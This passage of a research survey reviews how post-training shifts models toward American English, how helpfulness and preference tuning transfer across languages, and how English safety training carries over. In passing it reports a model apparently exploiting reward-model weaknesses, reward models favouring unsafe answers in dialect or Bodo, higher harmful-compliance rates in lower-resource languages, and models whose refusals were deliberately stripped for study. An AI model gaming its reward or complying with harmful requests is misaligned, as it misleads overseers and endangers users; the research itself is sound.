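A sequence that is twice as common in American books scores +1, and one that is twice as common in British books scores −1. DiAlign ignores sequences that contain names or consist only of very common words. It gives more weight to sequences whose frequencies differ greatly and to those that contain a word from the list. If S_US is the weighted sum of the positive scores and S_UK is the absolute value of the weighted sum of the negative scores, the text's American share is S_US / (S_US + S_UK). DiAlign labels the text American if that share is above one half. It correctly labelled 93% of 1,500 news passages from HuffPost and the BBC, but labelled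 about 10% of the British passages as American.

The researchers then asked ten chat models 600 questions, none of which contained a word from the list. Half came from web searches and half from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The researchers requested 50-word answers in either "English" or "British English (en-GB)". For six of the models, the table gives the share of answers that DiAlign classified as American.

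| Model | Search questions, English | Search questions, British English | Reddit questions, English | Reddit questions, British English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 45.3% | 77.0% | 34.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.7% | 42.3% | 73.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7% | 41.7% | 73.3% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 47.3% | 69.0% | 30.0% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74.0% | 69.7% | 73.3% | 67.0% |
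| Falcon3 7B | 73.7% | 66.0% | 66.0% | 63.3% |

With the neutral prompt, all ten models answered mostly in American English, between 66% and 79% of the time. Requesting British English made the larger models' answers much less American but hardly affected those of the three smallest. An answer still classified as American isn't necessarily a failure to comply, because a 50-word answer may contain no word that British writers spell differently, and DiAlign then has to classify it from slight differences in phrasing.

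All ten models are chat models from 2024 or early 2025, so the test can't show what their base models would have written. DiAlign classifies 72% to 80% of sampled pretraining documents as American. Chat models that reproduced the mix in their pretraining data would therefore give much the same results under the neutral prompt.

### The part that post-training might explain

One of the study's tests compares base models with their post-trained versions. The researchers wrote pairs of short sentences, such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", and kept only pairs whose sentences had the same number of tokens. They measured how much larger the average loss per token, −log π, was for the British version than for the American one.

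| Model family | Gap in base model | Gap after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.213 | 0.234 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.226 | 0.340 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.303 | 0.420 |

In a six-token sentence, a gap of 0.189 makes the American version about 3.1 times as probable as the British one, and a gap of 0.264 about 4.9 times. The preference for American spelling was already clear in the base models, and it was stronger after post-training in all five families.

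The researchers don't claim that American post-training data caused the increase, because each family's post-training differs in many ways. Post-training may also make a model more confident in general. If it widened the gap between any common word and a rarer alternative, the American lead would grow even if the model had learned nothing about regional English from the data. Testing word pairs with no regional difference would help distinguish these explanations.

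### Understanding American, Indian and Nigerian speakers

Ryan and colleagues tested how well chat models from 2023 understood American, Indian and Nigerian English. They used transcripts of speakers of each variety playing a game in which one player hints at a secret word, without saying certain forbidden words, and the other guesses it. The researchers kept only games in which the guesser was right, cut each transcript just before the correct guess and asked the model for the word.

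The base models guessed few words correctly, about 5% for Llama 2 7B and 8% for Mistral 7B, and their accuracy differed by only about 1 percentage point between groups of speakers. After post-training, the gap grew to as much as 17.1 points. Most of it appeared during instruction tuning, according to the gains for two chat models built on Mistral.

| Instruction-tuned model | Gain, Indian English | Gain, Nigerian English | Gain, American English |
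|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 15.2 points | 20.3 points | 29.3 points |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 20.3 points | 27.9 points | 36.3 points |

Preference tuning changed much less. It significantly improved accuracy on American English when it turned Mistral SFT into Zephyr, but made no significant changes between OpenChat and Starling.

Instruction tuning improved these models for every group, including Indian and Nigerian speakers, but it did harm by widening the gap between groups. OpenChat started at about 8% on both American and Indian games, and its gains imply that it then guessed roughly 44% of the words from the American games but only 28% from the Indian ones.

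The base models could have handled some of the three Englishes better than others and still shown only a small gap, because a model that rarely produces a valid guess scores close to zero on all of them. Instruction tuning may have exposed a difference left by pretraining by teaching the models to play the game. Some of the gap could also come from the hints, since the games were separate conversations, not translations of one another.

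### Agreement with opinions in seven countries

Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. For each question, they took the probabilities P that a model gave to the answer options and the shares Q of a country's respondents who chose them. Their measure of agreement was 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

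JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

Ryan and colleagues calculated how much more each model agreed with Americans than with people in other countries. Between Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, this gap grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. Llama 2 agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, by 2.5 points, but Llama 2 Chat agreed more with Americans, by 3.5. The other chat models showed similar trends. Agreement with Germans and Australians did not change significantly relative to agreement with Americans, so the shift was not towards American views in particular.

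Each figure is the model's agreement with Americans minus its agreement with the other country, so a growing American lead could mean closer agreement with Americans or weaker agreement with the other country. Part of the shift could also come from chat models being more confident in their answers. Suppose 80% of Americans and 50% of Nigerians answer yes to a question. A base model that puts 60% on yes is closer to the Nigerians, but a chat model that puts 95% on yes is closer to the Americans, although both models favour yes.

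### A biased reward model with an unaffected chat model

The reward model used to train Starling ranked the United States above every other country tested except Morocco. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score the same answer with each of 181 country names inserted. They ranked the countries on every question, reversed the ranking when the question was about something bad, and averaged the results. The final ranking closely matched American opinion in two Gallup polls, with rank correlations of 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023.

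Ryan and colleagues also ranked the countries by how predictable the same answers were to each chat model. Starling's ranking correlated poorly with the reward model's and was close to those of Mistral and Mistral's other descendants. The researchers infer that questions of this kind did not come up during preference tuning, so Starling kept its base model's preferences.

A bias in a reward model's scores does not necessarily appear in the chat model's behaviour. RLHF reweights answers by their reward only on the prompts used in training, and its effect on other prompts depends on how the model generalises. Even on a training prompt, a bias matters only if the sampled answers differ in the feature it favours. A bonus for English, for example, has no effect when all the sampled answers are in the same language.

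One such failure doesn't show that reward-model biases are usually harmless. How predictable an answer is also depends on how common the country's name is, which could hide a modest change in opinion. A more sensitive test would check whether the rewards correlate with the change in the answers' log-probabilities from OpenChat to Starling. They should, because under the exact solution for RLHF, training raises an answer's log-probability by r / β, minus a constant for the prompt.

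### African American Language in reward models

A preference for one variety of English could affect far more prompts than a preference among countries, because every English answer is in some variety. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada.

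One study tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer in mainstream American English. It used grammar and pronunciation rules to convert all the text to another dialect. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points on the converted text, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model gave a higher score to a refusal when the text was in mainstream English, but when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave a higher score to an answer that supplied a number.

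Mire and colleagues also found that when the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored a mainstream answer higher than its converted version, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations on average. Because both answers respond to the same prompt, this difference can influence a chat model in RLHF.

The converted text may partly explain this. In an earlier check of the pronunciation rules, African American Language speakers rated the rules' output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A reward model could mark down odd spelling without being biased against the variety. On 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly from Twitter, six models significantly preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred African American Language and two showed no significant preference. Those texts had no prompts and looked little like chat answers, so these results are also inconclusive.

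The loss of accuracy is the clearer problem, since it means poorer guidance on what is helpful or safe. It is less clear whether a chat model should reply in African American Language. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the variety rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one using standard English. Mire and colleagues did not train a chat model with any of the 17 reward models, so nobody knows how much of the preference would carry over to one.

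### Labellers' English and the word "delve"

Labellers may influence a model's vocabulary just by rating its answers. Willison (2024), in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, summarises the journalist Alex Hern's theory of why ChatGPT so often writes "delve". AI companies outsource labelling to countries such as Nigeria, where formal English has a slightly different vocabulary. If labellers prefer answers that sound like good English to them, preference tuning could spread their vocabulary to everyone who uses the model.

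Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve", that had become much more frequent in medical abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT overused. They then searched the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different national varieties, and found that these words were not especially common in any variety, including Nigerian English. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because most of the collections contain about a million words. A word used five times per million would appear only about five times in a collection that size, so a moderate difference could go unnoticed.

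There is better evidence that post-training causes the overuse, whatever the labellers' dialect. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward had the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the chat model's, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Of 32 words that earlier research had identified as typical of AI writing, 28 were more frequent in the chat model's text. Juzek and Ward attribute this mainly to preference tuning because they know of no evidence that the other stages contribute. Their comparison can't rule out instruction tuning, though, because the chat model had also been instruction-tuned.

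They therefore tested whether people prefer such words. They showed 400 participants, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. One abstract in each pair had many of the words typical of the chat model, and the other had few. Nearly half the ratings failed quality checks. In the remaining 4,039, participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference.

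Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of only about 0.1. With β = 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective would multiply the odds of the word-heavy abstract over the other by 2.6, and with β = 0.02 by about 120. A preference too slight for labellers to notice could therefore change a model's vocabulary considerably.

The 2025 experiment had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so it doesn't show that the preference comes from dialect. Juzek and Ward point out that labellers also tend to be young, and that people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. They also excluded "delve" and other notorious words from the experiment. In their 2024 experiment, 201 participants in India tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, and showed no significant preference for or against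 the other words. The 2025 participants chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". People may have learned to associate the best-known of these words with AI, in which case experiments run now can't show what labellers preferred before ChatGPT.

Similar habits in other languages are also hard to attribute to one dialect of English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1-mini complete up to 100,000 news sentences per language and compared its words with the original journalists'. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, and nouns such as "importance" in 20. English-speaking labellers might still have caused this indirectly, if a model that learns to stress importance in English does the same in other languages. But the model would then be carrying over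 a general habit of saying that things matter, which is not peculiar to Nigerian English.

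## How far helpfulness learned in English carries to other languages

Post-training in one language can improve a model's answers in another, an effect known as cross-lingual transfer. Much of what makes an answer helpful, such as finding the relevant sentence in a passage or setting out a calculation in steps, is the same in Finnish as in English. If transfer were complete, developers could collect all their instructions and preferences in English and only need to teach the model which language to answer in. Experiments since 2024 have found substantial transfer, but it is weakest for languages with little pretraining text. Most of the tests use questions translated from English.

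### Mostly English tuning, tested in nine languages

Ryan and colleagues also compared their 2023 chat models with the base models in nine languages, including Arabic and Telugu. In a reading test, the model chose among four lettered answers to a question about a short passage, and the researchers recorded the letter to which it gave the highest probability. In a question-answering test, the model had to write the answer itself, using a passage.

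Post-training improved the reading scores in most languages and never made them significantly worse. Question answering results were less consistent. Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. In Bengali, every chat model did worse than its base model, by 0.8% for Starling, 8.2% for Tülu 2, 9.7% for Zephyr and 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat.

Ryan and colleagues blame the loss in Bengali on a lack of instruction data, since they found only 71 Bengali examples in Tülu 2's mix and none in Zephyr's. That can't be the whole explanation, because Tülu 2's reading scores improved in all nine languages, including Bengali. The reading test is multiple choice, so it requires understanding Bengali but not writing it. In the other test, a chat model could find the right answer and still lose the point by giving it in English. Ryan and colleagues don't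 report the language of the answers, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from answering in the wrong language. The models also differ in too many ways to show what English data alone would do.

### Adding one language to English

In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the data with 220 instruction-tuning runs. They trained five base models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 22 mixtures of languages for each of two tasks. The tasks were grade-school mathematics and API calling, in which the model turns a user's request into a command for another program. An API-calling answer counts only if the command and all its values are exactly right. Every language had translations of the same examples, 10,000 for mathematics and about 3,000 for API calling.

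The table compares training on English alone with training on English plus Spanish, Japanese, Bengali or Swahili.

| Language of the test | Two languages beat English alone | Median gain, API calling | Median gain, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 87.5% of configurations | 9.3 points | 8.4 points |
| Other non-English languages | 74.4% | 3.4 points | 1.6 points |
| English | 75.0% | 0.9 points | 3.4 points |

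Judging from the design, these percentages correspond to 35 of 40 comparisons, 119 of 160 and 30 of 40. Some of the gains are small. The 1.6-point gain on the mathematics test, for example, is four problems out of 250.

The comparisons are also not independent, because each model has only one English-only run per task. If that run happened to go badly, all four two-language runs compared with it would look good. The published 95% interval for the other non-English languages, 67% to 81%, treats the 160 comparisons as independent, so it is probably too narrow. Still, the typical gain was positive for both tasks and all three groups of test languages, including English.

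### Adding data and replacing data

Experiments that replace English data with data in other languages have had less favourable results. According to a summary by Dhaliwal and colleagues, small replacements help, but larger ones bring diminishing returns and can make the model worse in English.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 English mathematics problems and wants to cover five languages, including English. Replacing 8,000 of them with problems in the other four languages keeps the total at 10,000, with 2,000 per language. Keeping them all and adding 10,000 in each other language raises the total to 50,000. If English performance drops after the replacement, the cause may be interference from the other languages or the loss of English examples. If it improves after the addition, the cause may be the variety of languages or the extra training.

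Dhaliwal and colleagues reduced the second problem by adding only translations, which contain no new mathematics, and by letting every run make up to six passes through its data. Some of it remains, because seeing a math problem reworded in English might help as much as seeing it in a second language. Finding out would require a control run with English paraphrases. The replacement experiments are more relevant to a developer with a fixed training budget, and the addition experiments to one who already has English data and can afford to translate it.

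With more than two training languages, scores in English, Spanish and Japanese levelled off, while those in lower-resource languages kept rising. The only clear decline was in the smallest model's API calling. In a regression over all the results, having the test language in the training data added about 9 points, while going from one training language to ten added less than 4.

Training on a variety of languages can partly make up for leaving out the test language. Dhaliwal and colleagues compared models trained on nine languages that did not include the test language with models trained on two languages that did. For Spanish and Japanese, the nine-language models were never significantly worse. For the lower-resource languages, they matched the two-language models in 62.5% of cases and never beat them.

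Transfer in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards follows a similar pattern. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) compares training languages across nine base models and finds that English is often not the best source for transfer. For two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali improved Chinese performance the most. Swahili and Telugu, however, each benefited more from training data in the same language than from data in other languages.

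### Preference tuning in one, five and 23 languages

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) varied the languages used for preference tuning. They started with Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model that had been instruction-tuned in 23 languages but not preference-tuned. The "unseen" languages in their results are therefore new only to preference tuning.

About 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT were translated into 22 other languages and used to build four training sets. The first had 50,000 prompts in English only. The second had 10,000 each in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. The third had 50,000 spread over all 23 languages, and the fourth had 10,000 in each of the 23, 230,000 in total. Because the first three sets are the same size, adding languages to them meant using fewer English prompts.

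Dang and colleagues trained versions of Aya with DPO and with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that, like GRPO, compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. DPO used fixed pairs of answers from other models, while RLOO used Aya's own answers. The same Cohere reward model labelled the pairs and scored Aya's answers.

GPT-4 Turbo then compared each tuned model with the original Aya on 200 translated prompts per language. A tuned model's lead is its win rate minus its loss rate.

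| Method and training data | Lead, English | Win rate, all 23 | Lead, all 23 | Win rate, unseen | Loss rate, unseen | Lead, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, English | 18.5 | 43.3% | 2.7 | 42.9% | 40.9% | 2.0 |
| DPO, 5 languages | 22.0 | 43.8% | 4.7 | 43.3% | 39.5% | 3.8 |
| DPO, 23 languages | 8.0 | 47.0% | 9.9 | – | – | – |
| DPO, 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 26.5 | 50.2% | 11.2 | – | – | – |
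| RLOO, English | 9.0 | 46.4% | 7.5 | 46.3% | 39.3% | 7.0 |
| RLOO, 5 languages | 25.0 | 54.4% | 18.6 | 54.9% | 35.5% | 19.4 |
| RLOO, 23 languages | 16.0 | 54.0% | 16.0 | – | – | – |
| RLOO, 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 18.0 | 53.4% | 16.4 | – | – | – |

(The paper prints 7.3 for the English-only RLOO lead in unseen languages, but its own win and loss rates differ by 7.0.)

English-only preference tuning helped in other languages, though only barely with DPO. After English-only RLOO, the tuned model won 46.3% of the comparisons in unseen languages, lost 39.3% and tied 14.4%. A win rate below 50% can still mean an improvement because the judge could call a tie. Leaving out the ties, the model won 54%.

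With five training languages, RLOO's win rate in unseen languages rose from 46.3% to 54.9%. The first average covers 22 languages and the second only 18, but the average over all 23 rose almost as much, from 46.4% to 54.4%. These figures imply a win rate of 52.6% in the five training languages, slightly below that in the 18 unseen ones, so the improvement was not confined to languages in the preference data.

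More data can't explain it either, because both sets had 50,000 prompts. Even in English, the win rate was higher with a fifth as many English prompts, although a win rate based on 200 prompts has a margin of error of about 7 points. Going from five languages to 23 did not raise RLOO's win rate any further on these prompts, but it raised the win rate in summarisation from 65.1% to 70.7%.

The larger set helped DPO but not RLOO, which got worse after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect that the model had started to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Preference tuning changed accuracy on other tests only slightly. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original on a multilingual knowledge test, and on mathematics problems it fell by 0.5 points with DPO and 1.5 with RLOO.

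### What the DPO pairs taught

After training on five languages, RLOO beat DPO by 11.6 points in unseen languages. Dang and colleagues attribute RLOO's advantage to learning from the model's own answers. DPO's fixed pairs also had a peculiarity that makes its results harder to interpret.

One answer in each pair came from Command R+, which wrote directly in the language of the prompt. The other came from Command, a Cohere model proficient mainly in English. For prompts in other languages, the researchers had Command answer in English and machine-translated the result. The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time.

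The labels therefore almost always rejected translated text, which partly taught the model to avoid the style of translations, as Dang and colleagues intended. But Command R+ is also the better multilingual model, so the 91% doesn't show how much of this was due to the translation itself.

Neither answer in the English pairs was a translation, so adding languages to the DPO data changed what the model learned from the pairs as well as the languages they were in. RLOO used only the prompts, which makes its results better evidence of cross-lingual transfer.

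### Using an English reward model for other languages

A developer without Turkish preference data could train a reward model on English judgements and use it to score Turkish answers. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Reuse Your Rewards*, using human ratings of summaries in six languages. They trained a separate reward model on each language's ratings and used each model to improve summaries in all six.

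The simpler of their two methods, best-of-n, has the instruction-tuned model write 64 summaries and the reward model pick one. All 64 are meant to be in the target language, so the choice shouldn't be affected if the reward model scores one language consistently higher than another. Two judges, Google's PaLM 2-L and GPT-4, compared the chosen summaries with the instruction-tuned model's ordinary output. The table shows how often they preferred the chosen summary.

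| Language of the summaries | Own reward model, PaLM 2-L | English reward model, PaLM 2-L | Own reward model, GPT-4 | English reward model, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3% | 56.4% | 49.0% | 52.6% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 66.1% | 59.8% | 62.7% |
| Russian | 63.6% | 70.7% | 63.0% | 70.2% |
| Turkish | 60.4% | 67.2% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| Vietnamese | 58.0% | 63.1% | 56.5% | 62.1% |

The English reward model did better than the one trained on the target language in every row, which is the basis for the claim that English preference data can beat data in the target language. But the English model was trained on 14,031 rated summaries, and the others on between 7,679 and 8,741 each. Wu and colleagues note that the amount of data doesn't predict how the languages rank as sources, but the extra data could still explain part of the English lead.

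The lead also depends on the method. With reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n, the win rates GPT-4 gave the English and own-language reward models were within a point of each other in all five languages. Human judges assessed only English and Spanish. They preferred the best-of-n Spanish summaries 67.4% of the time with the English reward model and 69.0% with the Spanish one. With reinforcement learning, the figures were 65.9% and 62.7%. Each figure is based on 100 to 250 comparisons, too few to say which reward model was better but enough to show that both helped.

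Transfer also works in the other direction, into English. In open-ended conversation, human judges preferred the best-of-n English answers 71.4% of the time when they were selected with a Spanish reward model and 67.6% of the time when they were selected with an English one.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model can overrate certain words in its training language, and that a chat model writing in the same language learns to exploit them. They found that the words in a summary, ignoring their order, explained 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores when the summary was in its training language and 63% when it was in another. The difference is in the expected direction but very small.

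### Original English data against its translation

Hong, Lee and colleagues trained reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs or on machine translations of those pairs (*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, 2024). They tested each model's pairwise accuracy on a translated version of RewardBench.

| Language of the test | Llama 3.2 3B, translated data | Llama 3.2 3B, English data | Qwen 2.5 3B, translated data | Qwen 2.5 3B, English data | Qwen 2.5 7B, translated data | Qwen 2.5 7B, English data |
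|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 69.6% | 70.7% |

English data led by 2.6 to 6.0 points in the 3-billion-parameter models. In the larger model, the lead shrank to about a point, and in Spanish it reversed. The experiment can't show that English preferences are better than preferences collected from Korean speakers, because its Korean data was machine-translated from the English data.

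Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On Chinese reasoning questions, which include code and mathematics, Llama scored 79.3% with English training data and 52.6% with Chinese. On ordinary Chinese chat, it scored 54.7% with English data, barely better than guessing, and 68.7% with Chinese. Machine translation may have damaged the code and mathematics in the training pairs while leaving the chat usable. For a developer who wants a better conversational model in Chinese, the chat score matters more than the average.

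Hong and colleagues propose that English training preserves more of what the starting model knows about other languages. They fed each reward model the same text in five languages and calculated

f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

from the singular values σ of the five resulting vectors. A value near 1 means that the vectors point in almost the same direction, so the model barely distinguishes the languages. Training on English changed f least and training on Korean changed it most. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. The starting models had probably seen a lot of similar English data in their own post-training, in which case English pairs would require less change whatever the effect on other languages.

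They then used the reward models to label answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and trained it on the labels with DPO. In all four languages, the English reward model gave results at least as good as the target language's own reward model. The largest gain over the chat model before DPO was 9.3 points, in Spanish.

### Where reward-model transfer fails

Neither set of experiments included a language with very little pretraining text. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models in several such languages of India. One model's scores separated safe from unsafe answers clearly in English and reasonably well in Hindi, but overlapped heavily in Bodo, a language of north-eastern India. When a user asked in Bodo how to start a car without its key, the unsafe answer scored higher (−2.45) than the safe one (−3.64). The material was translated, so poor translations may explain part of the failure.

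Ghosal and colleagues improved the reward model's scores without retraining it. They showed it example answers from related languages with more data, such as Hindi, and trained a search program to choose examples that made the difference between good and bad answers clear. In Bodo, this raised one reward model's accuracy by 12.8%.

Newer reward models do better in larger languages. According to *CroCo*, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B outperforms the models that Gureja and colleagues originally tested on their 23-language benchmark. That benchmark doesn't include Bodo, so it can't show whether the improvement extends to languages that small.

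### Treating the model's English answers as the standard

Some methods replace preference labels with the assumption that a model's English answers are its best. In *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B answer 1,000 prompts in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French and translate its answers. For a Russian prompt, they marked the English answer's Russian translation as preferred and the direct Russian answer as rejected. For an English prompt, they preferred the direct English answer to one translated from another language.

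These labels are almost the reverse of those in the Aya experiment, where the translated answer usually lost, probably because the models differ in how well they write in other languages. Command R+ was built for multilingual use, but Llama 3 8B often wrote poorly in languages other than English. GPT-4 rated Llama's direct answers 9.6 out of 10 in English, 4.7 in German, 2.2 in Russian and 0.8 in Japanese. Llama's translations of its English answers scored between 7.8 and 9.3 in the other languages.

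After two rounds of DPO with an added instruction-tuning loss, Llama's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 14.7% to 22.2%. Some of this gain came from answering in the right language. Yang and colleagues note that the original model often answered Russian and Japanese prompts in the wrong language. If it had answered a Russian prompt in English, the preference pair compared a Russian answer with an English one, so DPO trained the choice of language directly.

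The results by language fit this explanation. The win rate rose from 7.8% to 19.3% in Russian but only from 18.1% to 21.2% in Spanish, where the original answers were much better. The Spanish labels were also unreliable, since GPT-4 agreed with them in only 57% of the pairs it checked.

The English win rate also rose, from 24.9% to 34.1%, even though the preferred English answers were the model's own. The model must therefore have learned something about what to avoid from the rejected answers, which were translated from other languages. Plain instruction tuning on translated English answers, with no rejected answers, lowered the English win rate by 3 points.

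Later methods use English to judge answers in other languages. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a preference-tuned English model. *CM-Align* (2025) picks the English answer that agrees best with the model's other English answers, then prefers the answers in other languages that are most consistent with that one.

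When the two answers in a pair are in different languages, the language of the prompt matters too. *CroCo* tested three arrangements and found that the prompt should be in the language of the preferred answer, as the DPO derivation would suggest.

### When similarity to English becomes the reward

Tran, O’Sullivan and Nguyen (2026), in *LaCoMSA*, compare answers inside the model. They build on evidence that sentences with the same meaning have similar vectors in the middle layers, whatever their language. If h(y) is the middle-layer vector of, say, a French answer, and y₁ to y_N are the model's English answers to the same question, the basic reward is

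r(y) = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(h(y), h(yᵢ))

The cosine is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. The formula leaves an easy way to earn a high reward, which is to answer the French prompt in English. Tran and colleagues therefore multiply r by a weight that depends on

φ(y) = cos(g(y), c_French) − cos(g(y), c_English)

where g is the final-layer vector and each c is the average for texts in that language. An answer that looks more English than French in the final layer gets a lower weight.

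The starting model was a version of Llama 3 8B tuned on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, both almost entirely English. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length.

| Method | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.2% | 11.3% | 11.1% | 10.2% | 11.6% |
| Preferring translated English answers, one round | 18.7% | 14.0% | 12.7% | 11.3% | 12.9% |
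| English-tuned model as judge, two rounds | 21.2% | 16.9% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.1% |
| LaCoMSA without the language weight, two rounds | 26.0% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| LaCoMSA, two rounds | 22.8% | 18.6% | 14.7% | 17.9% | 18.6% |

Without the language weight, performance outside English almost collapsed, probably because the model learned to answer everything in English. Tran and colleagues had added the weight because of this problem. With it, the method raised the average win rate from 12.3% to 19.1%, the highest of the methods compared, though using an English-tuned judge worked better for Russian.

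### What an English standard can get wrong

Tran and colleagues criticise English-trained judges for bias towards dominant languages. Their own reward has a related weakness, since it still uses the English answers as the target. The language weight ensures that a French answer is in French but doesn't measure whether a French reader would want the same content.

If a user asks in German how much notice a tenant must give, the model's English answer might describe American leases, while its direct German answer gives the German rule. The translation method would label the American answer as preferred, and LaCoMSA could give the German answer a lower score because it differs from the English one. The same could happen with tone, for example if the English answer is more informal than a German reader expects. Training would then make the model's advice less useful, even though its German would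 become more fluent.

The published results don't show how often this happens, because the tests mostly leave out such questions. Dang and colleagues deliberately excluded instructions with cultural or geographical references from their test set. The win rates for the English-anchored methods come from translated English prompts. Wu and colleagues expect reward models to transfer less well on culture-specific tasks, but they did not test any such tasks.

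*CALM* (2025) describes an alternative, which is to ask a model the same question in several languages and treat the most common answer as correct, whichever languages it came from. The method then translates this answer into the languages where the model answered differently and uses it as the preferred answer there.

Voting across languages isn't always more accurate than relying on English. On mathematics problems, *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) reports that English outputs gave Qwen 2.5 7B a 1.4% larger improvement than outputs combined from all languages. The model already performed at least 18% better in English than in any other language. The paper still recommends combining languages, because English doesn't have such a large lead in every model and subject.

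Voting also makes sense only when the same answer is right in every language. This is true of arithmetic but not of the German tenant's question. There, the correct answer could lose to another country's rule if the model repeats that rule in more languages.

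## How far safety training in English carries to other languages

Safety training aims to make a model refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones, and avoid toxic text, such as slurs, that nobody asked for. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. A model that refused everything would never help with a crime or write a slur, but it would also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Safety training in English could improve one of these outcomes in Swahili without changing another.

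Most studies of refusals report an attack success rate, but they define it differently. Some count only harmful answers to harmful requests (the harmful-answer rate). Others count every answer that isn't a meaningful refusal, including gibberish (the failure rate). The two rates can differ greatly in languages that a model writes badly.

### Early findings

In 2024, Li, Yong and Bach found that preference tuning on English data alone made multilingual models write fewer toxic continuations in many other languages. Refusals seemed to carry over less well, since chat models that reliably refused harmful requests in English were more likely to comply in lower-resource languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety data sets were English-only.

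Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured the safety gap between English and other languages in chat models from 2024 by machine-translating 100 English safety questions into five languages. Gemma 2 9B failed on none of the English questions but on 26% of the Swahili ones. Qwen 2.5 7B failed on 13% in English and 98% in Swahili. However, Qwen's Swahili answers were often unrelated to the question, and these count as failures too.

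### Relearning to refuse in 12 European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal as the preferred answer and a compliant answer as the rejected one. They trained models with DPO on 2,889 pairs per language and tested them on 1,400 other requests per language. Two safety classifiers judged the answers, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed.

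Llama 3.1's existing safety training would have obscured the effect of the new data, so the researchers started from 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions whose refusals other developers had largely removed. The table gives average harmful-answer rates for higher-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and lower-resource ones (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

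| Checkpoint | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Starting model, refusals removed | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
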